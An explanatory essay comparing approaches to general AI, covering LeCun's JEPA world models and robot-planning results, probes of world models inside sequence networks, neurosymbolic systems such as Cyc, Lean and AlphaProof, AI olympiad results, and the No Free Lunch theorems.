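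A trained JEPA can plan. It encodes the present scene and a picture of the goal, and then considers a sequence of actions. The predictor works out the embedding after the first action, uses that to work out the next, and continues to the end of the sequence. The planner looks for the sequence whose final predicted embedding $\hat z_H$ is closest to the goal:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \lVert \hat z_H - E(o_{\text{goal}}) \rVert^2$$

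The robot carries out the first action or two, then looks again and makes a new plan. LeCun would add guardrails, which are penalties for predicted states that people want to avoid, such as an arm hitting somebody. He thinks this makes the system controllable by design. That would be an advantage over hoping that training has produced good behaviour, but a guardrail can't prevent an accident that the model fails to predict.

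LeCun contrasts this with agents based on language models, which he says choose actions with no way to imagine their effects. But models that reason in writing can consider consequences. A programming agent, for example, can write that a command would delete a folder the user needs, and then choose another command. It does this without a separate predictor or a systematic search.

### Do small errors add up?

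An older argument of LeCun's says that language models are doomed because they write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If these errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun wrote in his 2025 slides that this can't be fixed without a major redesign.

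The formula assumes that a mistake is permanent. But models often catch their own mistakes, as Patel told Sutton, and they can run a program and see it fail. Suppose a model on the right track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each token, and a model on the wrong track recovers with probability $r$. In the long run, it is on the right track $r/(r+e)$ of the time. If $e$ is 0.1% and $r$ is 2%, then however long the text gets, the model is on the right track about 95% of the time.

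Some mistakes are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and a model can't correct an error it never detects. Still, OpenAI's agents complete about a third of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which would be very hard to explain if errors could only accumulate. LeCun could say that written reasoning and outside checks are the redesign he asked for, although the network still produces one token at a time.

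World models have the same problem, because a planner feeds each prediction into the next. Wang, Cai and Hong show this in a simple case, where a quantity keeps 90% of its value at each step and then receives a random push. Their model learned the 90% rule almost exactly, but its average squared error still rose from 0.998 one step ahead to 5.10 sixteen steps ahead, because no model can know the pushes in advance and each one adds to the uncertainty. A robot deals with this by looking again after it acts, before going much further, much as a programming agent runs its tests.

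### V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of the design on physical robots. After pretraining on a million hours of video and a million images, it learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, which is very little for robotics. The researchers then ran the system in two laboratories where they had collected no training data.

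Given a picture of the goal, V-JEPA 2 moved the robot arm to the right position every time. It picked up a cup or box and put it in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, but for these longer tasks people also had to supply pictures of intermediate stages, such as the hand holding the cup. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position.

Predicting embeddings made planning much faster. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated pixels. This difference supports LeCun's claim about wasted effort, although 16 seconds is still too slow for most work around people.

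The system needs intermediate pictures because it plans at only one level of detail. Like Sutton, LeCun wants a system to plan a long trip in large steps, such as a flight and a taxi ride, before working out the small ones. In his design, each level of detail has its own world model and sets goals for the level below.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, built such a hierarchy with LeCun as one of the authors. Each level encodes the embeddings from the level below and predicts twice as far ahead per step. The top level plans toward the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the next level down, until the lowest level produces actual movements. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze, seeing only images. These were the success rates:

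| Levels in the hierarchy | Success in the maze |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 63% |

The higher levels kept information about the robot's position and discarded information about its legs, although they weren't explicitly instructed to. Legs swing back and forth too quickly to predict far ahead, whereas position changes slowly. Keeping mainly position also made progress easier to measure. At the lowest level, almost every distant part of the maze seemed equally far from the goal, but at higher levels the distance fell steadily along the corridors. Measuring distance this way wasn't enough by itself. A single-level planner that did so with the three-level model succeeded only 22% of the time. A hierarchy that used the same embedding at every level had a little over half the full system's success rate. So the robot benefited both from dividing the journey into stages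 and from having a simpler description of each stage.

The benefits were less general than LeCun's theory suggests. When the task was to push or lift a block, the higher levels discarded little, because nothing in those scenes changed much faster than the rest. On the pushing task, three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

Tests on real robot recordings exposed a more basic weakness in JEPAs, which learn to ignore what is unpredictable even when it is relevant. The recordings came from many different rooms, and the room was the easiest thing to predict because it hardly changes between frames. The encoder therefore encoded the room and left out the robot, and the resulting plans scored zero. Zhang and colleagues solved this by also training the network to predict, from two successive embeddings, which action had come between them,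 which requires it to keep track of the arm.

With this correction, a second level improved the plans made from real recordings. Zhang and colleagues scored those plans against the paths human operators had taken, and left control of a physical robot as a next step. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) points out that planning by repeated search takes a lot of computing power, and that a bad goal at a high level causes bad plans at every level below. A planner can also choose actions that look good only because its model's prediction is wrong. WARP-JEPA reduces this risk by keeping its proposals close to behaviour people have demonstrated.

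AMI Labs wants to go much further. The goals in LeCun's lecture include persistent memory, long chains of reasoning and the ability to do new tasks without training for them. He also wants to model complex systems such as jet engines, which can have more than 1,000 sensors, and perhaps eventually human cells and organs. V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA are evidence that planning with embeddings works for short movements and mazes. Neither shows that the approach leads to mathematics, programming and conversation, which language models can already do and any definition of AGI would require.

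### Predicting what would have happened

A basketball player who misses a shot can often tell whether they aimed badly or somebody bumped their arm. This requires knowing what would have happened if they had aimed differently and received exactly the same bump, which takes more than predicting the results of actions.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that ordinary experience alone, however much of it there is, can't enable a world model to answer questions about what would have happened under a different action. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each produces a random number between 0 and 1. You press the first and get 0.3. The second would have given 0.3 if the machine uses the same number for both buttons, or 0.7 if it subtracts the first button's number from 1. You can only press one button at a time, so the records would look the same in both cases.

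For many physical systems, an extra assumption solves the problem. The estimate for the alternative action $a'$ is

$$\hat z(a') = z_{\text{observed}} + \mu(a') - \mu(a)$$

where $\mu(a)$ is what the model predicts on average for the action $a$ that was really taken. Say a model expects one heading to carry a boat 10 metres east and another heading to carry it 4 metres. The boat takes the first heading and ends up 13 metres east, because a hidden current pushed it 3 metres. On the second heading it would have travelled 13 + 4 − 10 = 7 metres, since the same current would have added the same 3 metres.

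In four simulators, the model explained 38–46% of the variation in true outcomes before this correction and 86–96% after it, with no extra training. In 35–69% of cases where the system had missed a goal, the corrected model found an action that would have reached it. A planner with a perfect simulator, but no knowledge of what had actually happened, found one in 14–23% of cases.

The formula fails when the hidden factor multiplies the action instead of adding to it. If a worn motor delivers half of each command, a command to go 10 metres moves the boat 5, and a command to go 4 metres would have moved it 2. The formula gives 5 + 4 − 10 = −1, which would mean the boat moved backwards. The formula also fails when objects collide, which is a serious limitation for a robot that handles them. A system can't always determine from ordinary records whether the assumption holds.

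LeCun defines a world model as a causal model, which usefully improves one kind of causal reasoning. But the proof is about the data, so it gives a JEPA no special advantage. A language model that learned only from records of what happened would face the same gap.

### A small JEPA against a language model 660 times its size

Press coverage in late 2026 claimed that a small JEPA had beaten a language model 660 times its size. The numbers come from *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), which compared a JEPA with 109 million parameters to Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion. The ratio is right, but the comparison did not test writing, answering questions or controlling a robot.

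Balestriero and LeCun measured how closely the embeddings of two text models, the JEPA and Qwen, resemble those of DINOv2, a model that has seen only images. They took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each caption they found the ten other captions the text model placed nearest to it, and for each picture the ten other pictures DINOv2 placed nearest. They counted an overlap when two captions were neighbours and their pictures were too. The average overlap was 18.4% for the JEPA and 15.4% for Qwen, compared with about 1% by chance.

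Balestriero and LeCun's phrase "within noise" refers to comparisons between smaller JEPAs and language models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The lead over the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model is larger, but it depends on the training settings. The 18.4% is an average of three training runs. A fourth run, with one setting doubled, reached only 12.1%, well below Qwen. After seeing this result, Balestriero and LeCun used the better setting for the later runs. Averaging all four runs gives 16.8%, which is still ahead of Qwen.

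The JEPA also benefited from vision. It learned by matching different descriptions of the same image, most of them written by an AI system that could see the images. When the researchers replaced these with paraphrases from a text-only model, a smaller JEPA's score fell from 10.7% to 6.0%. Balestriero and LeCun also say that their theory doesn't cover world models that predict the results of actions, the kind LeCun wants for planning. The experiment is good evidence that matching descriptions of one scene is an efficient way to make text embeddings resemble image embeddings, but it provides very little evidence about which approach leads to AGI.

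The experiment also provides evidence in favour of language models. Qwen2.5-72B learned from text alone, yet the scenes it treats as similar match those an image model treats as similar about fifteen times as often as chance would predict. Language evidently carries a fair amount of information about how the visible world is organised.

### Do language models contain a map of the world?

Researchers have looked for world models inside networks that only predict sequences. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one such network, Othello-GPT, on games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no rules or description of the board. The network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

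Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small second network that predicts the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% on an untrained copy of the network, so its accuracy depended on what Othello-GPT had learned in training. The researchers also changed the internal activity so that it represented a different disc on one square. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, showing that it had learned a model of the board and used it to choose moves.

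In 2024, Vafa, Chen and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the networks produced valid routes nearly every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the routes implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others. When they forced one network to take a different legal turn about once in every hundred choices, its share of valid routes fell from almost 100% to about two thirds, although a driver with an accurate map would have found another way.

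The two studies are consistent, because a network builds whatever internal model helps it make the predictions it is trained on. If a patchwork of memorised routes is good enough, it may never learn the map. Networks trained on random journeys coped better with detours than one trained on the shortest routes, presumably because their training data included what happens after a strange turn. Both studies used small networks trained only on Othello or taxi routes, so they don't show how accurate GPT-6.2 Astra's model of the world is. They show that learning from sequences can produce a world model, and that near-perfect scores on familiar cases don't prove that it has. LeCun's broad claim that language models lack any real model of the world is therefore too strong, but his worry about how they behave when something unexpected happens is reasonable.

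### Language models in control of robots

By November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had tested general-purpose language models more directly by giving them control of a simulated humanoid robot and ten tasks to do. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. This is strong evidence against the idea that a system based on language can't deal with the physical world. But Astra still often failed, and a simulator leaves out many of the difficulties of handling real objects, such as worn joints and slippery surfaces.

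The same month, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, its latest model for controlling robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Neither V-JEPA 2 nor H-JEPA has been tried on real factory work. At that rate, a robot that handles 1,000 parts a day would still get about 40 wrong. A production line is also much more orderly than a kitchen, because the same parts arrive in the same way all day.

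The 96% and V-JEPA 2's 65–80% don't show which approach is better, because the robots and tasks were different, and V-JEPA 2 is more than a year older and had to work in unfamiliar laboratories after very little robot training. The success at Mercedes also doesn't show how much the robot gained from learning from language and how much from practice with robots. LeCun could accept the result and still say that the system needed far more examples than a person would.

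His own example suggests a better test, in which both kinds of system get the same robot and the same 62 hours of recordings, and each has to clear the table in an unfamiliar kitchen. The language model would already have been trained on human writing about plates and dishwashers, and the JEPA on a million hours of video.

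## The case for combining neural networks with explicit rules and search

LeCun's world models and today's language models both learn what usually happens, but some tasks require following a rule every time. A bank transfer must take exactly as much from one account as it adds to another, and every step of a proof must be valid. Gary Marcus and Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, doubt that networks trained on examples can follow such rules reliably. They think neurosymbolic systems, which add explicit rules or search to a network, are probably necessary for general-purpose AI, though not sufficient.

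### Rules and patterns

Marcus often explains the idea with the equation $y = 3x + 2$. The rule works for any value of $x$, so 3 gives 11 and 1,000,003 gives 3,000,011. A network that has only seen examples with $x$ between 0 and 100 may learn a curve that fits them well but is wrong outside that range. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, concludes that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalising, and that symbolic systems have the opposite strengths. He also wants AI to keep database-like records that separate individuals from kinds. Without them, a network that has learned that professors tend to write books may credit a particular professor with a book that doesn't exist.

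A network also gives some probability to outcomes that break a rule, such as a bank transfer that doesn't balance. If it gets one transfer in 100,000 wrong, a bank that makes a million transfers will have about ten bad ones. Developers can penalise such mistakes in training, but Belle and Marcus point out that the network may still break the rule afterwards. A few lines of ordinary code can block every transfer that doesn't balance.

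This is a good argument for putting the rule in code, but a weaker argument that AGI needs explicit rules built in. People also learn from examples and make mistakes in long calculations, so banks use software for arithmetic instead of relying on clerks. An AI that only has to match people could be just as fallible and use the same software.

### What Cyc was supposed to add

Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed joining language models to Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of common sense. Their paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, such as explaining its answers, making deductions and revising its beliefs.

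Suppose a woman sees her daughter take her first step, and someone asks whether the woman is smiling. The relevant rules include that people love their children, that a loved one's achievement makes people happy, and that happy people smile. An inference engine assumes that she isn't smiling and combines this assumption with the rules until it reaches a contradiction. It can then conclude that she is smiling, and the steps it took explain the conclusion.

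Cyc's logic is exact, but its rules are only usually true, so small errors can add up as LeCun says they do in language models. Cyc often produced arguments of a hundred steps, and even if each step had a 99% chance of being right, such an argument would be sound only 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge the problem, and Cyc tried to limit it by weighing arguments for and against each answer.

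The history of Cyc also counts against relying on one general reasoning engine. A logic that can express anything people say in English is extremely slow to reason with, so Cyc's developers built more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one just for quadratic equations, and kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat says in a footnote that the prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so the team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier.

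Lenat and Marcus suggest that Cyc could reject a language model's false statements, write common-sense sentences for it to train on, and supply explanations. In a project they describe with the Cleveland Clinic, statistics had linked patients' mutations to diseases, but many of the links were spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of biological causes that could explain each link. Researchers could then check patients' records for other effects predicted from the chain, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level. The paper doesn't give a success rate. Cyc had little influence on other researchers, possibly because it was a closed system, according to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025). Most recent hybrids use other symbolic tools.

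### Three ways to combine them

The simplest hybrid lets a model propose answers and uses ordinary software to check them. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Checking a proposed answer, such as 83 × 97, takes one multiplication, which is less work than finding it. If the model is right only once in 100 attempts, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct answer, and the software will identify it. This works only where an exact check exists, which excludes tasks such as writing a moving eulogy.

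A model can also translate a problem into logic or code and leave the reasoning to a solver, as in a system called Logic-LM. Given that Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cal, the model writes $A > B$ and $B > C$, and the solver works out that Ann is the oldest. The solver would still make no mistakes with 50 people and hundreds of clues, but it can only reason from what the model wrote. Lenat and Marcus give the example of "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother", which have the same grammar but different logic, since Swedes share a king but not a mother. If a model translated both sentences the same way, the solver could conclude that all Swedes have the same mother. When Cyc's developers asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked nearly right, but it treated the date as the thing doing the touching.

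The remaining design, program synthesis, searches for a program that fits some examples. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, favours this approach. Say the inputs 1, 2 and 3 should give 5, 8 and 11. "Add 4" fits only the first example, while "multiply by 3, then add 2" fits them all and also works for new inputs. The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 20 operations, there are 400 two-step programs but 25.6 billion eight-step ones. Chollet therefore wants a neural network to guide the search. If it could narrow the choice to three operations at each step, only 6,561 eight-step programs would be left. The search would fail, though, if the network ruled out an operation that the right program needed.

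### How Lean checks a proof

The best-known checker for mathematics is Lean, a programming language in which people can write theorems and proofs as code. Lean defines addition of whole numbers by two rules, $n + 0 = n$ and $n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1$. Neither rule directly gives $0 + n = n$, so this needs a proof.

The person writing the proof gives Lean a command, called a tactic, to use induction. This splits the goal into two smaller ones. The first is $0 + 0 = 0$, which follows from the first rule. The second is to show that if the claim holds for a number $k$, it also holds for $k + 1$. By the second rule, $0 + (k + 1)$ equals $(0 + k) + 1$, and this equals $k + 1$ because we assumed $0 + k = k$. Both goals are now proved, so the theorem holds for every whole number.

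Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof made of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel rejects any proof with a gap, whether a mathematician, a language model or a random generator wrote it. A reader has to trust the kernel and the basic axioms, but not the model. Anyone who doubts the kernel can run the proof through a separately written checker.

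Lean doesn't check whether a theorem says what its author meant. Its natural numbers have no negatives, for example, so 3 − 5 is 0, which can change the meaning of a formula. If a theorem assumes that some number is both even and odd, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept the proof. Somebody still has to read the statement carefully, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

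Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry. The engine derives everything it can from the known facts, but it can't add new points to the diagram, which many proofs require. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), the language model then suggests a point, the engine makes more deductions, and the two repeat these steps until they complete the proof.

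Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The model might suggest marking D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so the engine can deduce that they are congruent and that the two angles are equal. A useless suggestion would waste time but couldn't make the proof wrong, because the engine makes all the deductions.

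AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Its developers had reported that an older algebraic technique, Wu's method, solved only ten. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) solved 21 without a neural network by combining Wu's method with other classical techniques. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27. AlphaGeometry's language model therefore helped, but by much less than the original comparison suggested.

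The formal language limited the system too. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the improved version could express 88% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 and solved 84% of the full set, or about 95% of those it could express.

AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton used as an example of learning from experience, works on other kinds of mathematics. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs, using a language model to suggest steps. It learned by AlphaZero's method, but was rewarded for proofs that Lean accepted instead of for winning games. Each verified proof made the model better at finding the next. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, stress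 that Lean gives the system a reliable way to check its reasoning, which training on human text doesn't provide.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory at the 2024 Olympiad, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

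The conditions were easier than those for human contestants. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students had two sessions of four and a half hours each. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) took the results as support for hybrid systems.

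### Gold medals without Lean

A year later, general language models did better. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Demis Hassabis said the model worked "end-to-end in natural language", from the official problem to a finished proof, within the contest's time limit. OpenAI's model got the same score without access to tools or the internet. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both models solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth.

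In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote each scored a perfect 42 at the maths Olympiad. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the organisers graded both, and that only seven of 666 human contestants matched them. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that RedNote's model was the lightest of the three in its family. An American investor reported perfect scores for four other systems, but AI agents had graded those, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

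The 2025 results refute the claim that a language model needs a symbolic engine to write proofs at this level. They are a particular problem for the hybrid case because AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry were among its best examples, and a more general method overtook them within a year. That outcome is roughly what one would expect from Sutton's "Bitter Lesson".

Symbolic software may still have helped to train the winning models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's puzzles, says OpenAI's earlier model o1 was trained on reasoning in mathematics and code that formal checks had scored. It also says o1 searches through lines of reasoning and backtracks. These are old ideas from symbolic AI, though o1 searches within its own text. If such training turns out to be essential, building AGI could require symbolic tools, but the finished system could work without them. That is a weaker dependence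 than Belle and Marcus have in mind.

Lean is also still useful because it can check proofs automatically. Expert graders had to read the gold-medal models' proofs to find out whether they were right. That is practical for six problems a year, but not for thousands of long proofs, and an automatic checker becomes more useful when a model writes proofs faster than people can read them.

### Does running Python count?

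Marcus responds to the success of language models by arguing that many of them, such as OpenAI's o3, are now neurosymbolic because they run Python code. He quotes Chollet, who says that combining a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic, and that AlphaGo was too. Marcus also cites results showing that xAI's Grok 4 did much better on a hard exam when it could use tools.

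Critics think this gives up the argument. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* called it "a surrender", since by this standard the big AI companies have been winning with Marcus's method since 2022. Human programmers also do better with a computer, but nobody concludes that human intelligence needs one. Marcus replied to similar criticism in May 2026 that he sees the companies' use of such tools as his vindication rather than their failure.

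He has a fair historical point. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. He said that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". Today's models do run programs, but they usually write the programs themselves for the task at hand, using a skill they learned from data, rather than having people put them in.

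Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts as a symbolic component in the same way as a dedicated logic solver. If it does, almost any useful AI agent is neurosymbolic, and the claim that AGI must be neurosymbolic predicts very little. A stricter claim is that language models can't do certain tasks without outside symbolic tools. Researchers can test this by taking the tools away. The claim has failed for olympiad proofs, which language models have written without such tools.

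The testable and still open version of this case is that a general model with an ordinary computer won't be enough for AGI, so people must design in rules or a reasoning engine. Sutton rejects this version. He told Nature, in remarks that Scientific American reprinted, that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

The best evidence here for combining neural networks with explicit rules and search comes from a Tufts University robot study described in Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. The robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of pieces one at a time without ever putting a larger piece on a smaller one. The same rule works for a stack of any height: move everything above the largest piece aside, move that piece, and put the rest back on top. With three pieces, a hybrid with a symbolic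 planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the better of two models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. With four pieces, which the hybrid had not seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the other two models never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

But Marcus acknowledges that the Tufts system was built for this purpose, and he wants a system that can work out what each situation requires. The study also didn't include a general language model that could write its own planning program, which would be easy to do for such a well-known puzzle. A better test would give such a model a robot, a computer and a set of unfamiliar tasks, and measure whether a planner designed by people still improved the results.

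### How often language models guess

Marcus warned in 2001 that networks without separate records of individuals would make things up, which he called "an inevitable downside". Artificial Analysis, the firm that tested language models on a simulated humanoid, also measures how often they guess. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions. The firm calculates what share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly were ones it got wrong instead of admitting that it didn't know.

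In late 2026 the firm found large differences between leading language models. Suppose, for example, that two models each lack the answer to 400 questions. If one guesses half the time and the other one time in twenty, the first will give 200 wrong answers and the second 20.

Large differences between models of the same kind suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them, and that it isn't the unavoidable result of learning from data that Marcus's warning implies. Even a model that seldom guesses will get some facts wrong, though, and a hybrid that looked up each answer in a reliable database could do better wherever the database had an entry. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

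## The case that different problems need different tools

Some researchers think AI should use a different tool for each type of problem. A few lines of code can keep a bank's books in balance, for example, and nobody would train a neural network to do it. The weak form of their view is that for many tasks, a specialised method works better or costs less than a general one. The strong form is that no single method can produce general intelligence.

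Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, argued that AGI would need other techniques as well as deep learning. Deep learning, the method used to build language models, means training neural networks with many layers. Marcus wanted people to see it "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many". He compared it to a power screwdriver, which is useful to a builder who also has hammers and wrenches.

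Some of Marcus's examples no longer hold. He thought deep learning had little to offer on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin. He also wrote that it had no way to learn a concept from a definition, such as "schmister", his word for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Today's language models do both easily. That is a reason for caution when somebody says a task needs a different tool, though it doesn't show that deep learning can do everything.

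### No free lunch

Mathematics seems to support the strong form. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready proved that all search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Wolpert had already proved a similar theorem about learning, which is easier to work through.

Say there are five mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous. A learner finds out that three of them are edible and has to guess the other two. A sensible learner extends the pattern and guesses that both are edible. A contrary learner guesses that both are poisonous. There are four possible truths:

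| The other two mushrooms | Sensible learner's score | Contrary learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| edible, edible | 100% | 0% |
| edible, poisonous | 50% | 50% |
| poisonous, edible | 50% | 50% |
| poisonous, poisonous | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Any other pair of guesses also averages 50%, because for each unseen mushroom exactly half the possible truths agree with the guess. With $m$ unseen examples there are $2^m$ ways to label them. If $h(x_i)$ is the learner's guess for example $x_i$ and $f(x_i)$ is its true label, then

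$$\frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{f}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\,[\,h(x_i)=f(x_i)\,]=\frac{1}{2}$$

where the square bracket is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The three labels the learner has seen are no help, since every labelling of the other two is consistent with them.

The theorem about search works similarly. Suppose you are looking for the lowest point in a landscape by checking one place at a time. In most possible landscapes the heights are a random jumble, so knowing the height of one place doesn't help you predict the next. Averaged over all possible landscapes, walking downhill does no better than walking uphill. A method that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse, on average, across the rest.

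*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, uses this result against the most ambitious definitions of AGI. It argues that no system can do everything a computer could possibly do, and that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a fair objection to those definitions, but most definitions of AGI only require a system to do what people can do.

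### Why one learner can still do well on most problems

The 50% average depends on counting every possible labelling equally. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A very short program can produce a list of a million labels that alternate between yes and no, but fewer than one in a million lists can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and most of these sets of labels shrank a great deal.

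A learner biased toward simple explanations therefore has an advantage on real problems, and neural networks seem to have this bias even on data unlike the kind they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables about advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged the numbers into images, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. Such tables have no spatial layout, but the networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to new rows. GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to number sequences that a short formula could generate, and larger versions did so more strongly. Even untrained language models, with random weights, had some of the same bias.

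Where different problems do need different learners, a program can often choose between them by testing each one on data it kept aside. The risk is that with enough candidates, one of them will look good by luck. A standard bound, which Goldblum and colleagues also use, says that with probability $1-\delta$ the true error of every one of $M$ candidates exceeds its error on $n$ held-out examples by at most

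$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points for a single learner and 2.2 for a thousand. So one program can try a thousand learners and add only one percentage point to the margin.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) had already answered the point about real problems. He says that the theorems never assumed that all problems are equally likely in the real world, and that showing they aren't doesn't tell you which algorithm to use. His example is a scientist who tests several methods on held-out data and deliberately keeps the worst. Over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as one who keeps the best. Everybody prefers to keep the best, but Wolpert says that nobody has formally stated the assumption that justifies doing so.

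Wolpert is right that every learner relies on an assumption, and a preference for simplicity is one. But Goldblum and colleagues have evidence that this preference suits a wide range of real data, and someone building AGI needs no more than that. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give another reason to expect the theorem not to apply to real problems. If all target functions in a set are equally likely, algorithms perform equally well on average only when every way of shuffling a function's values gives another function in the set. A set of landscapes, for example, would have to include, for each real mountain range, versions with the same heights scattered at random. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition.

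The theorems also give no reason to prefer a collection of specialised tools to a single learner. Wolpert points out that a scientist who follows a fixed rule for choosing between methods is, mathematically, one more learning algorithm. A collection of specialised tools with a rule for choosing among them would therefore average 50% too.

LeCun and Hassabis argued over this in public in December 2025. LeCun cited people's weakness at chess as evidence that human intelligence only looks general. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replies that LeCun has confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but thinks brains and large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also finds it more impressive that people invented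 chess than that they play it imperfectly. LeCun and his co-authors answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both can be right, because AGI as most people define it would need to handle only about the same fraction of problems as people do.

### Five kinds of problem

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* also makes a more practical argument, based on what researchers call negative transfer. When one network learns several tasks, they can compete for its capacity or require conflicting changes to its weights. The paper therefore predicts that a system trained both to fold laundry and to model protein structures will model proteins less well than a specialist. It makes an exception for systems that specialise internally, for example by sending different inputs to different parts of the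 network. This is a large exception, since many large language models already work this way.

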